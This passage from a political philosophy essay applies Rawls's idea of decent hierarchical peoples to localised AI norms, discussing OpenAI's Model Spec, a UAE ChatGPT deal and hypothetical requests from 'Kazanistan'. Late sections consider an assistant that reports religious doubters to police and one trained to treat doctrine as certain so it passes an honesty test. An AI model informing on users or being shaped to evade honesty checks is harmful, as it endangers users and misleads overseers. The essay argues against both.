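But dissent must stay within the basic framework of the common good idea of justice (p. 72), and this limit affects some critics more than others. Suppose the would-be judge argues for opening the courts to non-Muslims. Kazanistan already lets them hold high military rank to strengthen their loyalty, so she can argue that judicial office would do the same. She is appealing to one of the rulers' own goals, so they owe her an answer. Now suppose another member argues that no state should have an official religion. He rejects one of Kazanistan's special priorities, which is to establish a decent Muslim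 people, so officials could say that his objection falls outside the framework and needs no reply.

He could still argue in terms the officials accept, for example by saying that Islam itself forbids the state to favour believers. Reformers in many traditions have done this, sometimes sincerely and with great success. But if he doesn't believe it, he has to choose between arguing insincerely and losing his right to an answer. A member of the established faith who likes the present arrangement never has to make that choice, so the right to dissent gives the least to people who disagree most with the arrangement.

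### Does protection require democracy?

All these protections depend on rulers whom the members cannot remove. Rawls thinks a decent government can work as long as its rulers do not become corrupt, either by favouring the rich or by enjoying power for its own sake (p. 75). If they do, the members can protest only to the corrupt rulers themselves.

Rawls grants in note 16 that only full democratic rights may prevent abuses in practice, but he sets the point aside by calling his remarks conceptual (p. 75). A few pages later, he accepts that "the case for liberal democracy is made" if the evidence of history and social theory is that hierarchies oppress their members and violate their human rights in every case, or "nearly always" (p. 79). His argument therefore depends on the evidence more than the word "conceptual" suggests.

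Political scientists usually study this question by measuring violations of physical integrity. Our World in Data's *Physical integrity rights score, 1946 to 2019*, for example, rates how well governments protect citizens from killings, torture, political imprisonment and disappearances. Many studies since the 1990s have found that democracies commit fewer of these abuses, even after allowing for wealth, population and war.

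Christian Davenport and David Armstrong compared 147 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that repression fell as democracy increased, but only above a certain level of democracy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues separated the elements of democracy and found that competition between several parties mattered most. Only the most fully democratic states had better records on repression.

This pattern may explain why human rights practices in Africa, the Middle East and East Asia did not seem to improve in the three decades before 2014, even though average levels of democracy rose by 45 to 60 per cent on one widely used index. Many of the new democracies may have stopped short of the level at which democracy protects people. Stricter monitoring may also have hidden some improvement, since human rights organisations now look harder for abuses.

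On the whole, these findings count against Rawls's view. A consultation hierarchy has no competing parties and no elections that could remove the rulers, so it lacks the feature that seems to protect people best. But the findings also suggest, in his favour, that a few democratic reforms in Kazanistan might not make its members any safer.

Democracy and physical integrity are linked partly because of how they are defined. A government that imprisons its political opponents scores badly on both physical integrity and most measures of democracy. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones tested how well different factors predict repression and found that democracy predicts some kinds of abuse much better than others, which they attribute partly to this overlap. Features of a country's legal system, by contrast, predicted repression well. Rawls could welcome this, because he relies on courts and on officials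 who must justify their decisions. But his account also requires those officials to be sincere, which no data set measures.

The studies compare averages and do not single out societies that meet Rawls's criteria, so they do not show that hierarchical regimes are "nearly always" oppressive in his sense. Such societies are very rare if they exist at all, and the studies give liberal governments a reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting that a particular hierarchy is decent. Rawls's conceptual reply covers how they should treat Kazanistan if it exists, but not how much they should trust a government that claims to resemble it.

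Some philosophers go further and argue that people have a human right to democracy. In *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* (2011), Thomas Christiano argues that people have this right because democracy protects other rights that nearly everyone accepts. On this view, the would-be judge should have a vote even if equality has no value in itself, because without it her safety depends on the goodwill of others.

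### Cohen's case against a human right to democracy

Joshua Cohen gives the best defence of Rawls's position in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*. He believes that justice requires democracy everywhere but denies that democracy is a human right. For Cohen, human rights are especially urgent standards that we can reasonably expect people of very different traditions to share. They secure membership in a political society. A member is someone whose good the society's institutions take into account, both in how they reach decisions and in what they decide. Democracy expresses the more demanding idea that members are equals.

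Membership requires what Cohen calls collective self-determination, which has three conditions. The political process must represent the diverse interests and opinions of those who have to obey the laws. Everyone must have the right to dissent and appeal. The government must normally explain its decisions publicly by reference to the common good of the whole society. A state could meet all three conditions and still reserve its offices for one religion.

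Cohen gives several reasons for asking no more than this as a matter of human rights. He argues that where democratic ideas have little resonance in a country's culture, the value of self-determination itself counts against requiring democracy. Peter (2015) says in *A Human Right to Democracy?* that many opponents of such a right rely on this conflict with self-determination. Cohen adds that people can be obligated to obey institutions that are not fully just, and he thinks outsiders may not forcibly change arrangements that the members have a duty to obey. He also argues that because reasonable people disagree about justice, a standard for all societies should demand less than any one view of justice does.

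Cohen replies to the charge that this is patronising by saying that he applies the same standard to everyone. He holds that justice requires democracy in both Kazanistan and Canada, but that human rights don't require it in either country. This is a fair answer, but it offers less reassurance to the would-be judge than to a Canadian, who already has a vote.

Cohen also answers the argument that a lack of democracy has bad consequences. Famine, tyranny and aggression do tend to occur where there is no democracy, but such countries usually lack the rule of law, free speech and collective self-determination as well. China had none of these during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, so it is hard to blame the absence of democracy in particular. Statistical research has the same difficulty, because researchers can rarely observe a country with strong rights of dissent and no competitive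 elections.

This reply helps Rawls less than it first appears to. Cohen defends a society whose members have rights of dissent, expression and conscience, all of which he counts as human rights. He says the argument from self-determination is also stronger if the society provides decent levels of health, education and economic security, because its defenders can then answer the charge that one group simply dominates the others. Rawls's list of human rights includes no right to free expression or education. Anyone who uses Cohen's argument to defend decent peoples should therefore add these rights to the list, which would also close the gap that Shang found.

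Benhabib considers Cohen's position self-contradictory and asks how he can separate representation and accountability from democratic equality. In her view, justifying a rule to someone means respecting that person's capacity to accept or reject the reasons for it. She allows that countries may spell out human rights in different ways, but holds that claims about which variations are valid depend on a right to self-government.

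The charge of contradiction seems too strong. A government can be accountable to the would-be judge without treating her as an equal, by hearing her objection, recording it and replying carefully. But Benhabib's question is harder to answer when the dispute is about the exclusion itself. If she thinks the reply misrepresents her country's idea of justice, she can appeal, but the highest judges who hear her appeal will all be Muslims, because the rule she is challenging bars everyone else from those posts.

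## What would Rawls's scheme look like if it governed AI norms?

The rulers of Kazanistan decide who may become a judge. They might also want to decide how an AI system answers a student who asks whether the state should have a religion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, drew on *The Law of Peoples* when he considered whether AI should follow the principles of the society that uses it. Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel doubted that discovering the true moral theory would settle which values to use, because even a correct theory would not convince everyone, and whoever built it into a powerful technology would be imposing it on people who disagreed. He looked instead for a fair way to choose principles that people could accept for different reasons.

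### Gabriel's proposal and its limits

As Gabriel reads Rawls, non-liberal societies may have their own overlapping consensus on principles of justice. Their members, like citizens of a liberal society, then live under principles they have endorsed, so the problem of imposing values largely disappears. This suggests aligning each AI system with the principles of the society where people use it, "so long as these principles command the right kind of support". Gabriel finds the idea intuitively appealing and thinks societies already act on it. In the United States, for example, critics have objected that parole recommendation software departs from the notions of fairness underlying the criminal justice system.

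This reading makes decent peoples sound more united than they are in Rawls's book. The non-Muslim who wants to be a judge lives under principles that the rulers have explained to her but that she may never have endorsed. If "the right kind of support" means only what Rawls requires of a decent people, Gabriel's proposal prevents one society from imposing its values on another but does not prevent rulers from imposing theirs on their own people.

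Gabriel gives three reasons why domestic principles can guide AI only up to a point. One is that public ideas of justice vary and some permit oppression. He argues that, unless we accept a naive relativism, governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there. Designers may have to build in constraints even against practices that most of a society supports. Rawls addresses the same problem with the human rights minimum and the criteria of decency.

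Societies may also clash even when none of their principles is oppressive. Gabriel cites Joshua Greene, who argues that decent, morally motivated people often conflict because they have different commonsense views about what is right. If each society had AI systems that followed its own views, the systems could reproduce these conflicts. Rawls's remedy for conflict between peoples is a set of principles they all accept.

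Gabriel's remaining reason has no equivalent in Rawls. A constitution applies within a country's borders, but advanced AI may be a global technology that nobody can easily divide by country. Gabriel compares it to the internet, which governments and companies have altered in different places, although its basic design and protocols still matter everywhere. OpenAI's way of localising ChatGPT partly supports his view. According to Albergotti, the company adds new layers of training to an existing model because retraining its models for each country would cost too much. A government can therefore influence a system's dialect and the subjects it avoids, but it does not control the original training that gave the model most of its knowledge.

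Gabriel then looks for global principles in human rights and in what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. But his three reasons leave room for societies to decide some AI norms for themselves, and Rawls's categories suggest which ones.

### A scheme in four parts

Under this scheme, a human rights minimum would bind every AI system. Each people that passed a test of decency would set its own local norms and agree on shared norms with the other peoples that passed. Neither Rawls nor Gabriel proposed it.

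Rawls's human rights are claims people have on their own society, so someone would have to translate them into norms for AI. The right to life would rule out helping a militia plan a massacre. Freedom from slavery would rule out helping an employer trace workers who have escaped forced labour, and liberty of conscience would rule out identifying members of a minority faith for the police to harass. Under formal equality, a system that advises officials on permits would have to treat similar applications alike. Rawls's list does not include freedom of expression, so this minimum would not stop a government from having a system decline political questions.

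Above the minimum, each people would settle the norms for AI systems used within its own society. A decent people would do so through its consultation hierarchy. Suppose Kazanistan's education ministry wants an AI tutor to teach the official religion as true. The ministry would have to put the plan to the bodies that represent each group, including Christians and Jews, and reply conscientiously to their objections. It could then go ahead, as long as followers of other religions could still practise in peace.

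Some uses of AI affect other peoples, such as helping a user attack a foreign hospital's computers or spread forged documents before another country's election. Peoples would agree on shared norms for these uses through representatives who choose behind a veil of ignorance, as in Rawls's procedure. For AI norms, the representatives should also not know whether their people has its own AI provider, since a people with a leading provider might prefer norms that suit it.

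Benevolent absolutisms fail Rawls's test of decency, but he still protects them from sanctions, so such a society could regulate AI by law without foreign governments punishing it. That protection would not entitle its government to have a foreign provider train a system to its wishes, because this would be a request for help, and a duty to refrain from sanctions does not include a duty to help.

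| Kind of society | Local norms for a foreign provider's systems | Shared norms |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | Set them, within the limits of their own constitutions | Take part |
| Decent peoples | Set them after consulting every group | Take part |
| Burdened societies | Receive help with access and language, and set norms once they are well-ordered | Take part once they are well-ordered |
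| Benevolent absolutisms | May regulate AI by law, but have no claim to a system built to their wishes | Take no part |
| Outlaw states | Have no claim, and other peoples may restrict what they can buy | Take no part |

### Where the fit is poor

A provider has no territory or citizens, so it is not a people, and it may have commercial reasons for accepting or refusing a request. Rawls's duties of toleration apply to peoples and the governments that act for them, not to private associations. A private company could therefore refuse Kazanistan's request without violating any duty that Rawls describes.

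Declining to supply a product is also not a sanction in Rawls's sense, because a provider can refuse to build a chatbot for a monarchy without trying to change its society. The refusal would come closer to a sanction if the provider offered to build it in return for elections. It would become one if a liberal government ordered all its providers to refuse until the monarchy held elections, and Rawls would object to that order if the monarchy were decent.

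However, a leading provider has more power over a society than most private associations do. OpenAI describes AI as critical national infrastructure, on a par with electricity, and notes that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models. If a single company controlled a country's electricity, few people would think it was entitled to cut off supply just because it disliked the constitution. How far this comparison holds depends on the alternatives. Governments and their opponents can both adapt open models, which anyone may download. Albergotti expects that governments will find it hard to control open models small enough to run on a phone, especially if dissidents share versions that question their rulers. As these alternatives improve, one provider's refusal to serve a society does less harm and is less like an embargo.

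Providers are also badly placed to apply the test of decency, because they may profit from a favourable result. MGX, an investment vehicle backed by the Abu Dhabi company G42, bought into OpenAI in October 2025 in a share sale that valued the company at $500 billion. Four months later, when Albergotti reported on OpenAI's talks with G42, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking a further $50 billion. This is a good reason to have someone else judge whether a government consults its people, though it does not show that investment influenced the talks. Several peoples could set up a common body to do this judging.

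### OpenAI's promises

On 6 February 2026, the day Albergotti's article appeared, OpenAI published its localisation policy. The policy refers to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The Spec's "red-line principles" cover all uses of the models, including those by governments. Nobody may use the models to facilitate severe harms such as genocide, torture, forced labour, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI also says it will not allow manipulation, "targeted or scaled exclusion", or uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes, and it promises to safeguard privacy.

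These red lines are the closest thing in practice to a minimum that binds every system. They overlap with Rawls's list of human rights on life, slavery and the persecution of religious minorities, but they also protect civic participation, which his list omits. It is unclear what protecting civic participation would mean in a country without competitive elections. If it covers only existing channels, it gives the members of an absolutism very little. In a decent people, it could at least protect the consultation hierarchy, for instance against a ministry that used AI to invent thousands of letters of support.

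OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, chiefly ChatGPT. One is that localisation may not change the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI says each response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It says it will also mark anything it has added. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to use system messages, the instructions OpenAI itself adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in these products.

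The legal exception is brief but important. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Governments have no rank, but they can pass laws, and OpenAI exempts legal compliance from the rule that localisation may not override the Spec's firmer principles. Albergotti gives the example of a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asked about gay rights might get a message that her request violates the law. She would not get an answer, but she would learn that a restriction exists, which she needs to know before she can object to it.

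These further promises also do not bind OpenAI's customers, though the company encourages developers and organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to keep them. It gives developers wide latitude, partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors. That assumption is reasonable for shopping apps but poor for a ministry, whose staff and citizens can't switch to a rival. OpenAI's other safeguard, that users can always turn to the company's own consumer products, is more convincing here. The company planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates, subject to local law.

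On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a revised Spec organised around five values, including honesty and human agency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the red-line principles had not changed and that the ranking of instructions was fundamentally the same. The promises about consumer products were in the 2025 version's section on red lines, so they seem to have survived, along with the exemption for legal compliance. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law when it explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules. That could increase the influence of governments that write restrictive laws.

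Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec contains guidance on following social norms. Most of the Spec's rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company intends than of what a localised system will do.

### Four requests from Kazanistan

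To see how the scheme differs from OpenAI's rules, suppose that Kazanistan has passed the test of decency and asks OpenAI for four things.

| Request | Under the four-part scheme | Under OpenAI's published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Use the local dialect and religious calendar | Kazanistan may decide | OpenAI may agree |
| Decline to criticise the official religion | Kazanistan may decide, after consulting every group | In ChatGPT, only if the law requires it, with a notice to the user; a version for the government has no such guarantee |
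| Report users to the police if they ask about leaving the official religion | Forbidden, because it violates the human rights minimum | Forbidden by the red line against persecution |
| Make AI systems in every country decline to criticise Islam | Other peoples would have to agree | OpenAI decides what the Spec contains |

The scheme and OpenAI's rules agree about the dialect and the police, which are the easy cases, but differ over restricting criticism of the official religion. The scheme would allow Kazanistan this restriction because its institutions are decent and it has heard the groups that object. For ChatGPT, OpenAI would look at whether a law requires the restriction, regardless of whether the ruler consulted anyone before signing it.

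The request about every country shows that nothing like an agreement among peoples currently governs OpenAI's shared norms. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and that staff from several departments approve the final text. The company also collects public feedback, and Constantin reports that it asked people where they disagree with the balance in the new version. This somewhat resembles consultation in Kazanistan, since outsiders can influence a decision that others make. But the rulers of a decent people have to hear every group and answer its objections, while a public request for feedback gathers views only from those who choose to respond.

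### Would the scheme have admitted the Emirati request?

According to Albergotti, OpenAI was designing the Emirati version of ChatGPT for use by the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the United Arab Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs OpenAI's partner, G42, and heads the country's largest sovereign wealth fund.

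Rawls's criteria would apply first to the society making such a request. A decent people has no aggressive aims. OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for terrorism and other violence, but its localisation policy sets no condition about a government's conduct abroad. A decent people also secures the human rights minimum. OpenAI's red lines forbid using its models for persecution or torture, but nothing in the published policy would disqualify a government that tortured prisoners without AI from requesting a chatbot in the local dialect.

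The policy also sets no condition about consultation. OpenAI wants local systems to reflect "cultural norms and values", but it does not say how it would tell whether a norm belongs to a society or only to its rulers. Rawls judges officials' good faith by their willingness to defend the society's laws in public. OpenAI's notices about missing content give users a reason, but the company gives it rather than officials, and a notice may say that the law forbids an answer without explaining why the country has that law. OpenAI may examine governments privately before it agrees to work with them, but such checks would not tell the people who live under those governments what standard it applied.

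The Emirati request would probably have failed under this scheme, because the United Arab Emirates is not among the three real societies that Förster found to meet Rawls's criteria. Her assessment dates from 2012, and a government could try to show that it was wrong or out of date, but it would need evidence that its groups are heard and that officials answer them. A request made through a company chaired by a member of the ruling family does not provide that evidence.

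If the country did pass the test, the political line alone would not justify refusing. Rawls lets a decent people have official doctrines and leaves freedom of expression off his list, so a government could have its chatbot present the government's opinions. The scheme would forbid this only if the chatbot interfered with something decency requires, for example by hiding a minority's right to challenge a decision. Rawls's criteria are more permissive on this point than OpenAI's promises to ChatGPT users, but much stricter about which governments may make requests.

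Rejection would not prevent all business with the country either. Rawls does not ask liberal peoples to stop trading with a society merely because it isn't decent, and many uses of AI give a government little control over what a system tells people about politics. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on four agreements that Abu Dhabi announced on 2 November 2026. In one project, models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. An importer could use that record to show that officials had treated a similar application differently, which would support formal equality, though the record would not show whether the rule itself is fair.

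Another of the agreements runs for five years and would bring OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools through Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. The norms of these models matter to many more people than those of a tool for civil servants, so there is a stronger case for asking how the country chose any local norms.

### Testing the norm or the society

OpenAI could defend its approach by saying that limits on outputs are the same for everyone and don't require a company to judge countries' constitutions. An engineer can check whether a model helps with persecution, but would find it much harder to check whether a king takes objections seriously. A company that publicly declared some of its customers indecent might also cause the resentment that Rawls feared, and it would have less authority to make that judgment than another people has.

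These are good reasons not to let a provider judge whole societies, but weaker reasons for it to accept every lawful request. It could instead ask for evidence of which groups the government consulted about the particular norm, what they objected to and how officials replied. For example, it could refuse restrictions on religious questions until it had seen what religious minorities said about those restrictions. This would be easier than assessing a constitution, and it would give those minorities an official answer they could quote later.

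A government could still stage the consultation, and a provider that sees only the paperwork could mistake it for a real one. Publishing the objections and replies would help, because members of the groups could then say whether the record is accurate. But they could do so only if they were free to speak, which Rawls's minimum does not guarantee.

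## Would local AI norms set by a decent people wrong its own members?

Even an honest consultation can lead to a norm that wrongs someone. Suppose that Kazanistan passes the test of decency, hears every group, and publishes their objections along with its replies. It then asks a foreign provider for an assistant that anyone in the country can use on a phone. The government wants the assistant to:

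- (a) follow local manners and the local calendar of holidays;
- (b) leave out arguments for leaving the established religion, and tell the user that it has done so;
- (c) state as fact that the established religion is true, and report users who express doubts about it.

These are local norms. Leaving aside any effect on users abroad, the people who could complain about them are Kazanistan's own members.

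### The requests under the criteria of decency

Request (a) passes easily, since nothing in the human rights minimum prevents an assistant from knowing when the official religion's festivals fall.

Request (b) probably passes too, since the minimum does not include freedom of expression, and a Muslim who leaves the faith would still be safe from punishment. But the minimum does include freedom of thought, and it is hard to think freely about a choice without access to the reasons on one side. Whether the request meets Rawls's criteria therefore depends on how people in Kazanistan get their information. They keep their freedom of thought if the assistant is one source among many, but this is much less clear if nearly everything they read comes through it.

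Request (c) combines two norms: the assistant reports doubters, and it asserts that the religion is true. Reporting doubters fails Rawls's criteria even if the police never act, because people who know that the assistant reports them will be afraid to express doubts. Asserting the religion's truth meets the criteria, for the same reason that Kazanistan may have an AI tutor teach the religion in schools. Rawls's criteria would thus allow an assistant to tell every Christian in the country that her religion is false, as long as it does not report her.

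### What members could say against each request

A Christian student would have little objection to (a). The assistant might wish her well for a fast she doesn't keep, or suggest recipes for another religion's feast. That is tiresome, but she can put up with it if the assistant remembers her correction.

(b) affects the student even though she does not belong to the established religion. The assistant will give her brother arguments for leaving Christianity but refuse to give his Muslim friend arguments for leaving Islam. The omission may also cover more than the government intended. An honest account of why Christians believe that Jesus was divine is also an argument against Islam, which denies it. A cautious filter would remove that account, and the student could no longer use the assistant to learn about her own faith. That would come close to denying her the conditions for practising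 it, so decency requires a narrow reading of (b).

The person with the strongest complaint against (b) is a Muslim who has begun to doubt. He still officially belongs to the established faith, so he is represented in the consultation hierarchy by a body whose members may well want the omission. Doubters have no body of their own, and they could hardly ask for one without revealing their doubt. The government could therefore follow all six of Rawls's guidelines and still never hear from the people whom (b) affects most.

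The student could object to (c) on the ground that she asked a question about history and was given doctrine. Even if she can tell the difference, her younger brother may not be able to. The reporting would affect her even if she never doubted anything. She could not be sure which questions count as doubt, so she would probably stop asking about religion altogether.

### What an assistant adds to schools and censors

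Kazanistan could do much of this without AI. Its schools could teach the official religion as true, and its censors could keep certain books out of the shops. But pupils in a class hear the same lesson and can discuss it afterwards, while an assistant answers each person privately and may answer the same question differently. The body that represents Christians can read a textbook before objecting to it, but it can't read its members' conversations with the assistant, and shouldn't. To find out what the assistant omits, it would need to be able to put test questions to it directly.

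People also use assistants for more purposes than any one book. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) notes that language models increasingly serve as a primary source of information and advice, and cites research linking the way people relate to them with greater trust, dependence and susceptibility to persuasion. It adds that models also work inside search and content moderation, where users may not notice them. Suppose the doubter reads the notice in (b) and looks elsewhere. If the same model selects his search results, he may meet the same omission again, this time without a notice.

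Finally, Rawls gives liberal peoples reasons to permit the injustice in a decent people, but those reasons do not extend to helping carry it out, as a provider would by training the assistant. A foreign publisher whose novel is banned in Kazanistan has done nothing to readers there, whereas one that cuts a chapter to print a special edition for them has helped decide what they may see. It therefore owes them a justification. It can tell them that the government asked for the cut, but this doesn't explain why they should accept it.

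How complicit the provider is depends on what it contributes. For (b), it has to decide what counts as an argument for leaving Islam, which makes it one of the censors. For (c), its system would collect evidence against people who confided in it. The provider might answer that Kazanistan would otherwise adapt an open model and do the same things alone. This partly defends the filtering in (b), because the provider could insist on a narrower filter than officials would write for themselves. It doesn't defend the reporting in (c), which would be unacceptable however carefully the provider did it.

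### How far the members of a people agree

The government might say that its requests only reflect Kazanistan's values. Researchers have long disagreed about how much a country's people share the same values. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy as highly important. Only conformity values, which concern following rules and meeting others' expectations, seemed like values that a national culture might share.

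The exception gives Kazanistan some support, since (b) calls for its members to conform. But the finding about autonomy is evidence that concern for autonomy isn't peculiarly Western, though people who value autonomy may disagree about what it requires.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, defend the nation as a unit of culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging many people's answers removes random noise and reveals a nation's central tendencies. They have a point about noise, since careless survey answers count as variation within a country and make simple comparisons exaggerate how much compatriots disagree. But describing a nation by its average doesn't give anyone the authority to decide what a particular member may read. Averaging also removes a Christian's considered disagreement along with the careless answers.

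Wightman and her co-authors compared both kinds of difference directly. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, none of them adapted to a particular country, and measured how closely the models' answers matched those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in how well a model matched a person. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 social traits explained together, including education, income and religion. Country and traits combined explained between 28 and 43 per cent, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. On 21 questions about personal values, as opposed to opinions on wider issues, country explained much less for most models.

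### Whether adapted models represent minorities

An assistant that knows only that its user lives in Kazanistan may treat her as an average inhabitant. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that the country a user named strongly affected how individualist or collectivist three models' answers were, more than any other signal tested. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that models could roughly describe countries that differ greatly from English-speaking ones, but were worse at distinguishing between similar countries.

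The language of the prompt can further blur differences between countries. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that models gave more similar answers for different Arabic-speaking countries when prompted in Arabic than in English, although surveys show that people in those countries differ. The variation between countries fell by about a third or a sixth, depending on how the researchers framed the questions.

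Differences within a country are harder still. *TALES* (2025) examines the stories that models write about India and warns that treating a non-Western region as a single culture hides harm to communities within it. The models misrepresented Indian culture more often in languages with fewer digital resources and for people from lesser-known regions.

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the Christian student's case. It compares models with national surveys from 12 countries and territories in Asia. On a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect match with public opinion, GPT-4o-Mini scored about 95 per cent on questions that did not mention religion and about 90 per cent on those that did. In a separate test about Indian religious groups, the same model rated negative descriptions of Sunni and Shia Muslims, Jains and Parsis as more plausible than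 positive ones. It did the opposite for Hindus, but also for Sikhs and Christians, so being a minority does not explain the whole pattern.

Naming the country or using a local language partly narrowed the gap between model and public. For one model in Sri Lanka, prompts in Sinhala reduced one measure of that gap by about 31 per cent but barely changed another. Sinhala is the majority's language, so this improvement may not have reached the Tamil-speaking minority.

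GPT-4o-Mini is an old model, and most of this research tested prompts rather than models that a provider had trained for one government. Training on good local data might represent minorities better, but whoever selects the data decides whose views count as local. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the values that AI systems should follow into universal values, those of nations and industries, and those of organisations, with the higher levels constraining the lower ones. It expressly leaves out the values of individuals. A provider using this scheme could record Kazanistan's official religion at the national level, but would have no separate place for a member's reasons for rejecting it. Rawls's international original position has much the same gap, because its parties represent peoples rather than individuals.

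Even a perfect survey of Kazanistan might not measure what its members want from AI. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, argue that national surveys are imperfect proxies for people's values because those values depend on the particular AI system and what people use it for. Someone may want the state to honour Islam and still want a straight answer when she asks an assistant about her doubts.

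### A fixed floor under local norms

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, do not think a provider should settle such matters by finding out what most people believe. They propose a floor for every system. Its goal is competence, meaning the ability to solve the user's actual problem, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue that goal. Above the floor, they welcome adaptation to local custom in language, manners, holidays and dietary assumptions, and in advice on real trade-offs, such as how much weight to give to family in planning a career. They would not accept a value that falls below the floor, however many people held it.

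However sincerely Kazanistan consulted its members, the resulting norms would still have to meet the floor. Kazeev and Phan worry that if the parties to a negotiation hold values that violate the floor, they may reach an agreement that endorses those values.

Their argument depends partly on surveys showing that many people hold views no provider should adopt, but some of these surveys support it less directly than they suggest. For example, they cite a finding that roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt consider it common to get a job through personal connections, but people can say a practice is common without approving of it.

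They also write that roughly 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. UNICEF's *New global data expose acute prevalence of violence against children* (2014) confirms the figure for adults. UN News' *Evidence on rampant violence against children 'compels us to act'*, a summary of the same research, reports that about two thirds of children regularly undergo physical punishment; the higher figure may rest on a broader definition. Either way, the practice is far more widespread than the belief that it is necessary. A model that followed the majority of adults worldwide would not endorse the practice, but one that followed the majority in Swaziland would, since 82 per cent of adults there think it necessary.

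Kazeev and Phan's example about leaving Islam is the most relevant to Kazanistan. They say that majorities in several Muslim-majority countries support religious penalties that include death for apostasy. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013) found that many Muslims want Islamic law, or sharia, to be the official law, but also found widespread support for democracy and religious freedom. Among Muslims who wanted sharia as official law, 76 per cent in the typical country surveyed in South Asia favoured the death penalty for leaving Islam, as did 56 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. Those shares exclude other Muslims, but WWRN's *64 percent of Muslims in Egypt and Pakistan support the death penalty* gives a figure for all Muslims in those two countries, so Kazeev and Phan's claim holds at least there.

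Their general point still holds after these corrections, since majorities do sometimes hold views that a provider should refuse to build in. But Pew interviewed only Muslims, so even an accurate figure of this kind describes the views of the established faith and leaves out the Christians and others who would also be subject to the resulting norm.

### Omission and compelled falsehood

Kazeev and Phan recognise that the law may conflict with honesty, and not only under oppressive governments. The European "right to be forgotten", for example, requires search engines to leave out certain results about a person. Kazeev and Phan expect providers to comply with such laws, but to read each one as narrowly as the law allows and to disclose what they have done. Where possible, the system should show which legal requirement affected an answer. If the law forbids that, the provider should publish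 a general description of that country's restrictions.

They take a different view of a law that compels a system to assert something false. Often the system can decline to discuss the subject, and so omit the truth instead of stating a falsehood. If the law requires the system to speak, no lawful answer can meet the floor, and the provider must either obey or leave the market.

Applied to Kazanistan, the floor and Rawls's criteria give different results.

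| Request | Criteria of decency | Kazeev and Phan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Local manners and holidays | Allowed | Allowed |
| (b) Omit arguments for leaving the religion, with a notice | Allowed after consultation, if other religions keep the conditions for their practice | Allowed if the law requires it, on the narrowest reading |
| (c) Assert the religion's truth as fact | Allowed | Forbidden |
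| (c) Report doubters | Forbidden | No clear rule |

The last row is surprising because an assistant that reported doubters openly, accurately and under a published law would seem to violate no part of the floor. Kazeev and Phan say that a system need not carry out every lawful request and that other safety limits remain, but they do not include privacy or freedom from persecution in the floor. A provider would therefore also need the human rights minimum.

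The ban on asserting the religion's truth also has a gap. Kazeev and Phan define honesty by comparing a system's statements with what it internally represents as likely. If a provider trained the assistant on official doctrine until it represented the doctrine as certain, the assistant could assert it and pass the test. Accuracy benchmarks would not help, because they cannot settle whether a religion is true. To close this gap, the floor would have to cover what a provider trains a system to represent as true, as well as the system's statements.

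They treat omission mainly as a practical matter, and expect providers to obey laws that require it rather than give up large markets. This leaves open whether a particular omission wrongs the user. The reasons that support the European rule do not carry over to (b), although both are omissions. The European rule at least protects a person's claim to be left alone, while (b) protects a doctrine from questions that a person wants to ask.

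### Can Kazanistan justify the omission?

Defenders of (b) could point out that many members want it. Some Muslims would surely prefer an assistant that did not argue against their faith, and a provider that gave them one would not wrong them. But their preference justifies only a setting they can turn on, not imposing it on the doubter, who wants to hear the arguments.

Kazanistan might limit (b) to Muslims, as many supporters of sharia would prefer. In most regions where Pew asked, at least half of sharia's supporters said that it should apply only to Muslims, although 55 per cent of all Egyptian Muslims wanted it to apply to everyone. Limiting (b) in this way would spare the Christian student but not the doubter. It would also require the assistant to know each user's religion, and a database of users' religions could later be used to identify people who leave the faith.

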